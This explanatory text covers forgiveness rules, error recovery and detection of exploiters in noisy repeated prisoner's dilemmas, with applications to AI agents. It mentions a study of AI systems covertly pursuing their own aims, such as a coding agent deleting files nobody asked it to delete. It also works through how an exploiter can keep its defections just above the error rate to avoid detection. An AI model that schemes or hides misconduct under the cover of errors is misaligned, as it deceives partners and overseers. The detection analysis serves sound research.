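The stricter limit is about 26% at δ = 0.9 and falls to zero at δ = 2/3. When δ is below 2/3, a partner gains from occasional defections even against strict tit-for-tat. Frequent errors also lower the limit, because they weaken the link between what the partner does and how the agent responds. If one move in ten flips, an agent dealing with a fully patient partner can forgive only about 23% of defections.

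Molander concluded that an agent can add some unconditional generosity without exposing itself to exploitation. This holds if the partner cares about its payoff, because such a partner does best by cooperating as long as the generosity stays within the limits. But a partner that defects anyway still takes more from a generous agent than from a strict one.

### Accepting deserved retaliation

Robert Sugden proposed a different repair in 1986, contrite tit-for-tat, in which the player that made the mistake lets its partner retaliate once and doesn't hit back. This requires keeping track of who is at fault, so Boerlijst and colleagues describe each player as having a good or bad standing. A player that cooperates is in good standing afterwards. A player that defects is in bad standing afterwards unless its partner had provoked it, meaning that the player was in good standing and the partner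 was not. A contrite player starts by cooperating and defects only when provoked.

Here is the same accident between two contrite players:

| Round | A | A's standing afterwards | B | B's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | defects by mistake | bad | cooperates | good |
| 3 | cooperates | good | defects | good |
| 4 | cooperates | good | cooperates | good |

B's retaliation in round 3 doesn't count against B, so A has no reason to retaliate in turn, and the feud ends after a single retaliation.

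An agent can't work out standing from a fixed number of recent moves. When two players have been taking turns defecting for a long time, their recent moves follow the same pattern, even though only the one that started is in the wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that even a very long memory fails if the feud began before the earliest move it holds. The agent has to record standing directly and update it every round.

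Contrition fails after a perception error, such as the one caused by a lost tracker entry. Suppose both agents cooperate in round 2 but B sees A defect.

| Round | What the agents do | According to B's record | According to A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both cooperate, but B sees A defect | A is in bad standing | Both are in good standing |
| 3 | B defects, A cooperates | A provoked B, and both are now in good standing | B is in bad standing |
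| 4 | B cooperates, A defects | A is in bad standing again | B provoked A, and both are now in good standing |
| 5 | B defects, A cooperates | As in round 3 | As in round 3 |

Both agents follow the rule perfectly and still alternate between cooperating and defecting, for an average payoff of 2.5. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, which studies cooperation between parties with conflicting accounts of their history, describes the same deadlock, in which apology becomes impossible because "each side thinks they are owed an apology".

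Generous tit-for-tat can end a feud even if the two agents never agree on who started it, because a generous agent responds only to the last move it saw and may forgive it. According to Boyd and Mathew (2021), generous tit-for-tat can cope with perception errors when they are rare, but nobody has shown that it sustains cooperation when they are frequent.

### Changing course after a bad result

An agent using win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. If A defects by accident, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. A perception error also corrects itself, but takes one round longer.

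*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists all 16 rules that respond in a fixed way to the previous round, and how often each cooperates with a copy of itself when errors are very rare. Tit-for-tat cooperates half the time. Only three rules return to full cooperation, and of these only win-stay, lose-shift can be stable, provided the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost.

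The rule's weakness is its response to mutual defection. Against a partner that always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the partner earns 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the rule resists invasion by other strategies only if T + δP < R + δR. With the standard payoffs this becomes 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which is false for every δ below 1. An agent with these payoffs should therefore not rely on the rule to deter exploitation.

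Prudent Pavlov, a more cautious version of Pavlov, returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It handles both kinds of error and limits a constant defector to an average of (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.33 points per round. With the standard payoffs, it is stable for δ above about 0.62. However, every accident leads to two full rounds of mutual defection.

It also matters whether the agents move at the same time or take turns, as coding agents do when they hand work back and forth. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects errors when players take turns. Two players using it scored 106.5 over a match, about as low as the 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players, while two players using Forgiver scored 174.8. Forgiver retaliates once and then cooperates whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same rule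 in the tests by Pal and colleagues, where moves were simultaneous and two copies would have kept feuding after one mistake. When they take turns, the retaliation is over before the other agent moves again, so the feud ends.

Tit-for-two-tats is simpler. The agent retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single accident provokes no retaliation. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* presents the rule as robust to errors while still resistant to exploitation. It does resist a partner that always defects, but a partner that defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 4. Axelrod calculated that tit-for-two-tats would have won his first tournament, but it did much worse in the second, where other programs exploited its leniency.

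### What an exploiter can take

The table below compares the rules under the standard payoffs. The second column shows how many points the two agents lose in total when both follow the rule and one defects by accident. The other columns show the long-run average payoff of a partner that always defects and of one that alternates between defecting and cooperating. A cooperating partner earns 3.

| Rule | Pair's loss from one accident | Constant defector earns | Alternating defector earns |
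|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 4 per round, without end | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 per round until the next error | 1 | 2.5 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2.33 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | 2.33 | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best here because it recovers from accidents with little loss and gives a constant defector nothing extra. But the table covers only implementation errors and is based on both agents using the same rule.

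A constant defector is a poor test of a forgiving rule. Against generous tit-for-tat, it earns well below 3 points per round, the payoff for mutual cooperation, but a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns the full 3. Tit-for-two-tats works against the constant defector and fails against the alternating partner. Exploiters that defect occasionally are also harder to distinguish from honest agents that make mistakes.

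Against a constant defector, a strict or contrite agent averages 1 point, a generous agent 0.67, and an agent using win-stay, lose-shift 0.5. The generous agent loses points here because it forgives, but forgiving also protects it against feuds with honest partners, so whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many honest partners there are.

Boerlijst and colleagues also construct rules that give every opponent the same average payoff, however it plays. Under one such rule, which gives every opponent an average of exactly 3, the agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates, forgives with probability 1/3 when the partner alone defected, and forgives with probability 2/3 when both did. Exploiting this agent doesn't change the partner's average payoff, so only the partner's good will keeps it cooperating.

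### How the rules fare in mixed company

Agents rarely get to choose which rules their partners follow. In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which strategies spread according to their scores. Generous players came to dominate, but Discover's *Forgiveness Math* reports that they needed help from less forgiving players, who later disappeared. Boerlijst and colleagues write that generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both need such help because they do badly among defectors. Contrite tit-for-tat can enter a population of defectors as easily as strict tit-for-tat can.

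A year later, Nowak and Sigmund ran longer simulations with mutation and a wide range of probabilistic strategies. To their surprise, win-stay, lose-shift succeeded (*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, 1993).

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift. They used tournaments, mathematical analysis and ecological simulation, in which rules that score well become more common. The only errors they modelled were implementation errors. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust, although it had succeeded two years earlier. The two results are compatible because a rule that can be exploited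 will do badly while exploiters are common but well once they are scarce.

Contrition repairs only an agent's own mistakes unless its partner also accepts retaliation. Suppose a contrite agent works with a strict tit-for-tat player. If the contrite agent defects by mistake, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the partner defects by mistake, the contrite agent retaliates, and the partner responds as if this were a new attack. The contrite agent sees that response as an unprovoked defection and retaliates again. Generosity, by contrast, can end a feud that either side started.

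Two rules that each correct errors perfectly against copies of themselves can fail to do so when they play each other. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated what happens when contrite tit-for-tat plays win-stay, lose-shift and implementation errors are rare. With the standard payoffs, each player averages 2.33, barely more than two strict tit-for-tat players. After a mistake by the win-stay, lose-shift player, the pair repeats a three-round cycle in which that player defects alone, then both defect, then the contrite player defects alone. This matters for AI agents from different developers, because each developer could test its agents against copies of themselves, find that they recover from every accident, and discover the problem only when the two products interact.

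The same researchers ran evolutionary simulations in which strategies could take standing into account. Each run started with a population of constant defectors, and new strategies appeared at random. Players again made only implementation errors, at a rate of 0.1%. When exploiting a cooperator earned 5.5 points, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it. When it earned 3.5 points, 71 did. The researchers conclude that contrite tit-for-tat can't persist once players also make perception errors.

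Other theoretical work supports forgiveness more generally. Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, analysed populations with any finite set of strategies and found that unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones as players become very patient and errors very rare. This makes forgiving strategies more likely to take over, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that when players make mistakes, constant defection can be as stable as a modified tit-for-tat.

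### What people do when partners make mistakes

Laboratory experiments with people have had similar results. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that people cooperated less under noise when their partner played strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect.

The most detailed experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round the match continued with probability 7/8, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group. In most groups, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's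 resulting move, not the one the partner had chosen.

Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate in the groups where cooperation was most valuable:

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Players returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |

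People became much more patient when they knew a defection might be an accident, and many said so in the questionnaire afterwards. They were somewhat more forgiving at the lower error rate than at the higher one, which Fudenberg and colleagues found surprising and left unexplained.

They then estimated which strategies people had used. At the higher error rate and the highest value of cooperation, only 7% played tit-for-tat, while about 63% used strategies that let at least one defection pass, including the 20% who played tit-for-two-tats. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in any group with the higher error rate, although it was an equilibrium in one of them, meaning nobody could gain by abandoning it if everyone else used it.

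The researchers used these estimates to calculate what each strategy would earn per match against the people in the experiment. The figures below are for the least and most valuable forms of cooperation, both with one move in eight reversed.

| Strategy | Cooperation gives the partner 3 | Cooperation gives the partner 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
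| Permanent retaliation | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 25.36 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |

The ranking almost reverses between the two columns. When cooperation was worth little, many people defected constantly, and forgiving them reduced a player's earnings. Patient players did better when cooperation was worth a lot. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

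Tit-for-two-tats did well partly because hardly anyone tried two strategies that exploit it. Defecting in the first round and then following the same rule would have earned a player slightly more, 29.73, and alternating between defection and cooperation could have exploited it far more heavily. People had about ten matches in which to learn, and these strategies may not have occurred to them. An AI agent that can simulate thousands of matches against a known rule is more likely to find them.

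### Setting the right amount

The right amount of forgiveness depends on how often partners make mistakes, what is at stake and who the partners are. An agent has to estimate all three, and getting any of them wrong is harmful.

Take the mix of partners. Suppose honest partners use the same version of generous tit-for-tat as the agent, 1% of moves between them flip, and the remaining partners always defect. Over long matches, the agent's average payoff is:

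| Chance of forgiving a defection | 10% of partners are defectors | 50% are defectors | 90% are defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict tit-for-tat) | 2.13 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| 1/10 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| 1/3 | 2.74 | 1.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 (always forgive) | 2.69 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

An agent that expects mostly honest partners would choose to forgive a third of defections. If 90% of its partners turn out to be defectors, it earns a fifth less than it would have with strict tit-for-tat. A strict agent among mostly honest partners loses about as much, giving up more than a fifth of what it could have earned. A low but positive rate of forgiveness is the safest choice in this example, since forgiving one defection in ten comes close to the best result in every column. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly finds that forgiveness is essential when there is noise but fails where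 exploiters dominate the population.

The table treats partners as fixed types. Always forgiving does fairly well in the first column only because the honest partners stay honest. If they can adapt, they will learn that defection has no consequences, and the limit of 1/3 applies again.

That limit depends on the stakes. If exploiting a cooperator earned 5.5 points instead of 5, the agent could forgive only one defection in six, and at 6 points it could forgive none. Job size matters too. If one job is k times as large as the next, defecting on it gains 2k points, and retaliation on the next job loses the defector at most 3 points. Even strict tit-for-tat therefore deters the defection only if k is 1.5 or less, so a partner could cooperate on small jobs and defect on a large one. An agent needs to forgive large losses less often, or have a stronger response than withholding cooperation once,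 such as fixed-length punishment.

The error rate is hard to estimate because an agent's records mix accidents with the retaliation they caused. When two generous agents forgive a third of defections and 1% of their moves flip by accident, about 2.9% of all their moves are defections. An agent that counted all of these as accidents would estimate an error rate almost three times the true rate. If the agents forgive only one defection in ten, the defection rate is about 8.5%. Between strict tit-for-tat players, it approaches 50%, however rare the errors are. To measure the error rate, an agent would have to count only defections that follow a round of mutual cooperation, and some of those could still be deliberate.

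Errors may also come in streaks. The calculations so far assume that mistakes are independent, but an agent with a broken tool or an expired password will fail repeatedly until someone fixes it. Two strict tit-for-tat players end up in permanent mutual defection after an outage of two rounds. Tit-for-two-tats survives outages of up to three rounds, but after four, each agent has seen two defections in a row and neither will cooperate again. Generous agents that forgive a third of defections return to mutual cooperation about four rounds after both start defecting, if the outage is over by then. Contrite agents recover fastest, because the agent that failed cooperates as soon as it can and accepts one last retaliation. This works however long the outage was, provided that both agents recorded the outage the same way.

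## Can an agent infer intent from its partner's behaviour?

Most forgiving rules depend only on a partner's last move or two, so an agent using them responds to a failure after fifty good rounds much as it would to a failure after three bad ones. An agent that keeps a longer record can judge intent better, because an exploiter's record eventually differs from an honest partner's. How long that takes depends mainly on how greedy the exploiter is.

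### Weighing the record

Suppose an honest partner defects by error in 10% of rounds, while an exploiter defects in 30%, partly by error and partly on purpose. A defection is then three times as likely to come from the exploiter (0.3/0.1). A cooperative move is somewhat less likely to, by a factor of 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines these factors with what the agent believed beforehand:

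odds of exploitation = earlier odds × 3 for every defection × 7/9 for every cooperative move.

Suppose an exploiter defects in 30% of rounds and a cooperative partner defects by mistake in 10%. Three defections in ten rounds then multiply the odds that the partner is an exploiter by 3³ × (7/9)⁷, or about 4.6. An agent that initially thought one partner in ten was an exploiter should now put the probability at 34%, while one that expected half of all partners to be exploiters should put it at 82%. Two agents can therefore reason correctly about the same conduct and still disagree, because they started with different expectations.

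An agent may also want to know whether a particular defection was an accident. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, derive this probability for a game in which each move flips with probability ε. A defection is more likely than not to be an accident only if the agent was more than 1 − ε sure that its partner would try to cooperate. With 10% errors, an agent that was 95% sure should put the chance of an accident at 68%, and one that was 80% sure should put it at 31%.

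An agent that has identified its partner as an exploiter still can't be sure whether a particular defection was deliberate. If the partner defects by mistake in 10% of rounds and on purpose in another 5%, two thirds of its defections are accidents.

### Deciding when the evidence is enough

The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, is a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The agent starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 3 or 7/9 after each round, as above. It accuses its partner if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, clears its partner if the ratio falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise plays another round. According to *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026), no other test with the same risks of error needs fewer observations on average.

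The thresholds depend on the risks the agent is willing to take of a false accusation (α) and a missed exploitation (β). *Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (2015) gives the upper threshold as (1 − β)/α and the lower one as β/(1 − α). If both risks are 5%, these are 19 and 1/19. The agent can then accuse its partner after three defections in a row, which bring the ratio to 27, or clear it after twelve cooperative moves in a row.

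Most records are mixed and take longer. In logarithms, an exploiter's average round adds

0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154

to the evidence. The upper threshold is at ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and the lower one at −2.94. Since 95% of exploiters end at the upper threshold and 5% at the lower, the average total at the end is about 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.154 gives about 17 rounds. The same calculation gives about 23 rounds to clear an honest partner. (These figures are slightly low, because the last move usually carries the total past the threshold.) A test with its length fixed in advance would need about 40 rounds for the same accuracy. If the agent wants only a 1% risk of false accusation, it will need about 27 rounds on average to identify the exploiter.

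All of this assumes that the agent knows how often honest partners fail. If an honest partner's tools fail in 20% of rounds, and the agent expects fewer failures, it will accuse the partner more than half the time. The agent should also leave out defections that its own behaviour provoked, or it will count retaliation as evidence of intent to exploit.

The test can use evidence other than moves. In *To snipe or not to snipe, that is the question!* (2019), an agent applies it to its own payoffs, comparing how likely each result would be in a fair group and in one with a deceptive member.

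### Hiding within the error rate

An exploiter can make itself harder to identify by defecting less often. If it defects in 15% of rounds, each defection multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and each cooperative move multiplies them by 17/18. An average round then adds about 0.012 to the evidence instead of 0.154, and identification takes about 217 rounds.

The exploiter gains less by doing this. Under the standard payoffs, each deliberate defection against a cooperator earns it 2 extra points. The table compares exploiters with an honest partner that errs in 10% of rounds. It assumes that the agent cooperates until it has identified the exploiter, and that the agent tests for the exploiter's exact rate of defection.

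| Exploiter defects in | Average rounds until identified | Extra points per round | Extra points before identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of rounds | 17 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 20% of rounds | 60 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 15% of rounds | 217 | 0.10 | 22 |
| 11% of rounds | 4,900 | 0.02 | 98 |

If an exploiter halves the amount by which its defection rate exceeds the error rate, its partner takes nearly four times as long to identify it, so the exploiter gains almost twice as much in total before being identified. Whether this slower approach is better for the exploiter depends on how long the relationship lasts and how much the exploiter values later rounds.

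The agent loses 3 points for every 2 that the exploiter gains, so it loses 0.15 points per round to the 15% exploiter. It might accept this loss if a new partner would be hard to find. It can also make such defections unprofitable without proving intent. If the partner is patient, retaliating against at least two of every three defections is enough, but this would also punish honest mistakes.

An agent may never detect an exploiter that defects less often than the kind it tests for. Suppose it tests whether its partner is honest and defects by mistake in 10% of rounds, or is an exploiter that defects in 30%. A partner that defects in fewer than about 19% of rounds will then look more honest over time. The agent would clear an exploiter that defects in 15% of rounds at least three times out of four.

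*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) presents a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that agents are behaving as expected. If the claim is true, the bets can't make money on average, so a large profit is evidence against it. The test spreads its stake over many sizes of bet, so it doesn't need to know the size of the deviation in advance. An agent can check the result after every round, indefinitely, and the total risk of a false alarm stays below the chosen limit. Repeating an ordinary test after every round wouldn't guarantee that limit.

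The test is still slow to detect small deviations. Gauthier and colleagues prove a bound on the average detection time that scales roughly with the inverse square of the deviation's size. Their main results concern departures from equilibrium, but they extend the method to departures from any specified policy, which could be honest play with a known error rate.

An exploiter can also cooperate until it is trusted and then start defecting. With the 10% and 30% rates, thirty cooperative moves in a row reduce the odds of exploitation by a factor of almost 1,900. Seven defections in a row would then return the odds to about where they started. To guard against this, an agent has to give old evidence less weight or allow for the possibility that its partner has changed.

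### Evidence other than frequency

The tests so far only count defections, but the circumstances of a failure can also be evidence of intent. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims. It gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent might be pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's, or it might have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The paper's classifier has instructions to assume an ordinary error when it is uncertain. The paper adds that this assumption will become less plausible for some behaviour as models become more capable.

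One useful sign is who benefits from the errors. If billing errors are equally likely to favour either side, the chance that eight in a row all favour the supplier is 1 in 256. But the supplier may have checks that catch undercharging and none that catch overcharging, in which case the remaining errors will favour it even though nobody planned this. In other tasks, errors can only favour the agent that makes them, as when an agent crashes halfway through a job and so does less work.

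Failures may also cluster on important jobs. An exploiter has good reason to wait for these, because a single retaliation on a smaller job may not deter it. But important jobs also tend to be harder. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step job 90% of the time but a thirty-step job only 74% of the time. These failure rates, 10% and 26%, are close to those of the honest partner and the exploiter in the worked example. A fair comparison of failure rates would need jobs of similar length and difficulty.

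If a partner fails mainly where monitoring is weak, it may be exploiting the lack of supervision. But monitoring often helps honest agents do better work, so they may also fail more where it is weak. A coding agent that can run the tests, for example, will fix many of its mistakes before anyone else sees them, as happened when Mediratta and colleagues let agents do so. Secretly inspecting a random sample of finished work avoids this problem because the inspections don't help the partner while it is working.

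Finally, an exploiter may correct its behaviour when its partner complains, but so may an honest agent that learns of a bug from the complaint. Continued failure isn't good evidence of exploitation either, since an agent with a broken tool or too little skill can't stop failing at will. Failures that cease after a complaint and return once inspections end are more suspicious, though an intermittent fault could produce the same pattern.

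These signs overlap because the most important jobs are often also the longest and hardest to inspect, so an agent that multiplied the odds separately for each sign would count some evidence twice. An exploiter that knows the signs can also avoid them, for example by making occasional errors at its own expense. Those errors reduce its profit, which helps the other agent even if the exploiter goes undetected.

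### Programs that model their partners

An early program for telling accidents from deliberate defections checks whether unusual behaviour persists. The program, described in *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006), learns rules for its partner's behaviour, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". When a move breaks one of these rules, the program carries on as if nothing had changed and counts further violations. It resets the count if the partner follows the rule again. If the count passes a threshold, the program concludes that the partner's behaviour has changed and learns new rules.

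Au and Nau entered nine versions in a 2005 tournament in which 10% of moves were flipped by accident. The best came third of 165 programs, behind two that had teams of helper programs feeding them points. Tit-for-tat came 33rd. The best version used a threshold of four violations. A high threshold makes sense because short runs of accidents are common. In a 200-round match with 10% errors, the chance of accidents in two consecutive rounds at some point is 84%, but the chance of four in a row is only 1.8%.

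The program also clearly won a later tournament with a 5% error rate, according to *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that the tournament had 176 strategies and that the program came 12th in the version without errors.

Au and Nau concede that their program can't recognise a "hypocrite", a partner that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation. Each such defection looks like noise, and the program discards it as soon as the partner behaves normally. A sequential test would eventually detect the hypocrite because it keeps adding up the evidence, but it reacts more slowly to a partner that suddenly turns hostile.

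Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, went further and built an agent that infers motives. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to explain behaviour by what others believe and want.) Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses the action that maximises

its own payoff + its partner's payoff × the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator.

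It therefore treats a partner's interests as equal to its own if it is certain the partner does the same, and ignores them if it is certain the partner doesn't.

In one of their games, Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to give the other 3 points, which loses the giver 1. By the formula, Bob gives as long as he thinks the probability that Alice is a reciprocator is above 1/3. He starts at 50%, with a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she is unconditionally generous. Suppose each type makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If Alice refuses to give on her first turn, Bob's estimate falls to 9% and he stops giving. But if both have already given once, a refusal leaves his estimate at 50% and he keeps giving. Whether Bob forgives a refusal therefore depends on the history of play rather than on a fixed probability.

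The meaning of Alice's refusal also depends on what Bob did. If he refused first, she may be a reciprocator who now distrusts him, so Bob has to estimate what Alice believes about him, and she has to estimate what he believes about her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless regress by having each agent assume that both saw the same events. Bob can then estimate Alice's beliefs by working out what any observer of those events would believe.

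The agent competed in simulated populations of ten, where successful types spread. In randomly generated games with a 2.5% error rate, it became more common than selfish and generous agents when each pair met at least three times. When pairs met nine times, it outcompeted selfish agents at error rates up to almost 30%.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against constant defection, constant cooperation, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, Forgiver and a family of extortion strategies. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, constant defectors dominated at all but the lowest error rates and the highest benefits of cooperation. When it was added, it became the most common type in nearly every condition, and average payoffs rose where it prevailed. It succeeded whether players moved simultaneously or took turns, whereas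 the most successful older strategy was different in each case.

Perception errors are harder for it, because agents that saw different events still assume they saw the same ones. In games where agents met only once but observed each other's dealings with everyone else, it could sustain cooperation at implementation error rates above 20%, but selfish agents took over at a perception error rate of 7.5%.

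The agent also had a large advantage in these simulations because it knew the error rate and its initial list of possible types included every type in the competition. A real exploiter might follow a strategy that isn't on the list.

Mahadew and Shock's agent also knows the error rate, but it has to learn how its partner responds. Using the standard payoffs, they compared it with a similar agent that treats every move as intended. They report that the agent that infers intentions had a consistent advantage against tit-for-tat. In their tuning runs, however, the two agents' scores differed by no more than 0.05 points per round with the settings they then selected.

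Scores differed more when agents were paired with copies of themselves. With 10% errors, two inferring agents averaged 2.76 points per round in the tuning runs, compared with 2.61 for two agents that assumed every move was intended. With 15% errors, the inferring agents averaged 2.36 and the others 2.51. In the main experiment, the inferring agents' rate of mutual cooperation fell to 25% at that error rate.

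This collapse happened because errors had provoked so much retaliation that hostile intentions had become common. Each agent correctly inferred that its partner meant to defect, and defected in return. Mahadew and Shock calculate that at a 15% error rate, an agent could still tell a hostile partner from an unlucky one about 97% of the time by watching five rounds, so the agents hadn't become worse at recognising accidents. Knowing that a move was deliberate doesn't help an agent much unless it also takes into account whether its own behaviour provoked the move. The Bayesian Reciprocator does this, which may be why pairs of them tolerate more errors, although the two studies used different games and measures.

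An agent can also use what it infers about a partner to exploit that partner. When play included any errors, Mahadew and Shock's agents learned how a win-stay, lose-shift partner responded and took advantage of it.

### When people can see what their partners intended

*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) tested how much perfect inference would help by showing people their partners' intended moves. It used the same design as the earlier experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, with one move in eight reversed. Cooperating brought the partner either 1.5 or 4 times what it cost the cooperator.

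| Share of moves that were cooperative | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

When people could see their partners' intentions, cooperation returned to about the level without errors. More people also used strategies that depend only on the previous round. Rand and colleagues suggest that the longer-memory strategies in the earlier experiment were attempts to work out what partners had intended.

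When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, 82% of responses matched the intention. The exceptions depended on how much cooperation was worth. When it was worth little, an estimated 15% of people were punitive, counting an accidental defection against their partner but giving no credit for accidental cooperation. Rand and colleagues suggest that these people may have disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first.

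When cooperation was worth more, about 19% of people were tolerant, meaning they retaliated only if the partner had both intended to defect and done so. The evidence for tolerance is weaker, because people cooperated after 36% of failed attempts to defect and 28% of successful ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

An agent that can accurately identify accidents should not assume that its partner will ignore them. An agent that can see which move its partner intended also can't tell the motive from that alone, since a deliberate defection may be exploitation or retaliation.

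### What language models manage

Language models quickly detect large changes. When opponents switched strategy in Singh's experiment, the best model took 3.7 rounds on average to adapt, while people took 5.4. This is weak evidence that models are faster, because only ten people took part and the paper's introduction says the models were slower. In any case, a switch to constant defection is easy to detect. In the worked example, three defections in a row were enough for an accusation.

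To recognise slower patterns, an agent must combine evidence from many rounds. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested this with three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played repeated games against opponents with fixed but hidden strategies, as well as a poker game and a game of hidden identities. They gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and their updates moved further from Bayes' rule as the games went on. An exploiter could take advantage of the uneven weighting by behaving well at the start and just before an important decision.

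The models' stated beliefs were usually less accurate than the estimates that the researchers read from the models' internal activations. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that the models would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on these internal estimates. An agent's activations may therefore contain evidence that its partner is unreliable even when the agent doesn't report it or act on it.

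Anthropic tested whether its models notice a liar without being warned. In each run, a model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the others' reports. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

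The test measures whether a model can identify an unreliable source, not whether it can infer intent. Every false report was a lie, so a model that ignored the scout because it seemed incompetent would have scored just as well as one that recognised the deception. A version with both a lying scout and one that makes honest mistakes would come closer to testing inference of intent.

Anthropic's other test shows that more suspicion doesn't always help. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while individual members held the facts that showed the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs. Groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than guessing, although a single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.

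An agent doesn't have to treat all lone dissenters alike. The lying scout contradicts others about something they have also seen, while the group member with the decisive fact reports something nobody else knows. An agent could therefore reduce its trust in sources whose claims have proved false, but not in sources that only reach a different conclusion. Some groups may also have failed because the member with the decisive fact never mentioned it.

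Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so resisting liars doesn't have to come at the expense of listening to dissenters.

Researchers can also train separate programs to recognise an agent's strategy. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on simulated games in which players used constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. The best classifier, a neural network that reads moves in order, identified the strategy about 94% of the time at a 5% error rate. Reading moves in order made it less sensitive to isolated errors than classifiers that treat the whole game as a single list of features.

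Huynh and colleagues then applied the classifier to games between language models, keeping only labels assigned with more than 90% confidence. It labelled 46.5% of Llama 3.1 405B's games as win-stay, lose-shift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was constant cooperation, at 31.7%. The 94% figure overstates how reliable these labels are, because the classifier had to choose one of four strategies even if the model was following none of them, and the games lasted only ten rounds. The researchers note that such short records often fit several strategies, so they added rules that assign every label consistent with the moves.

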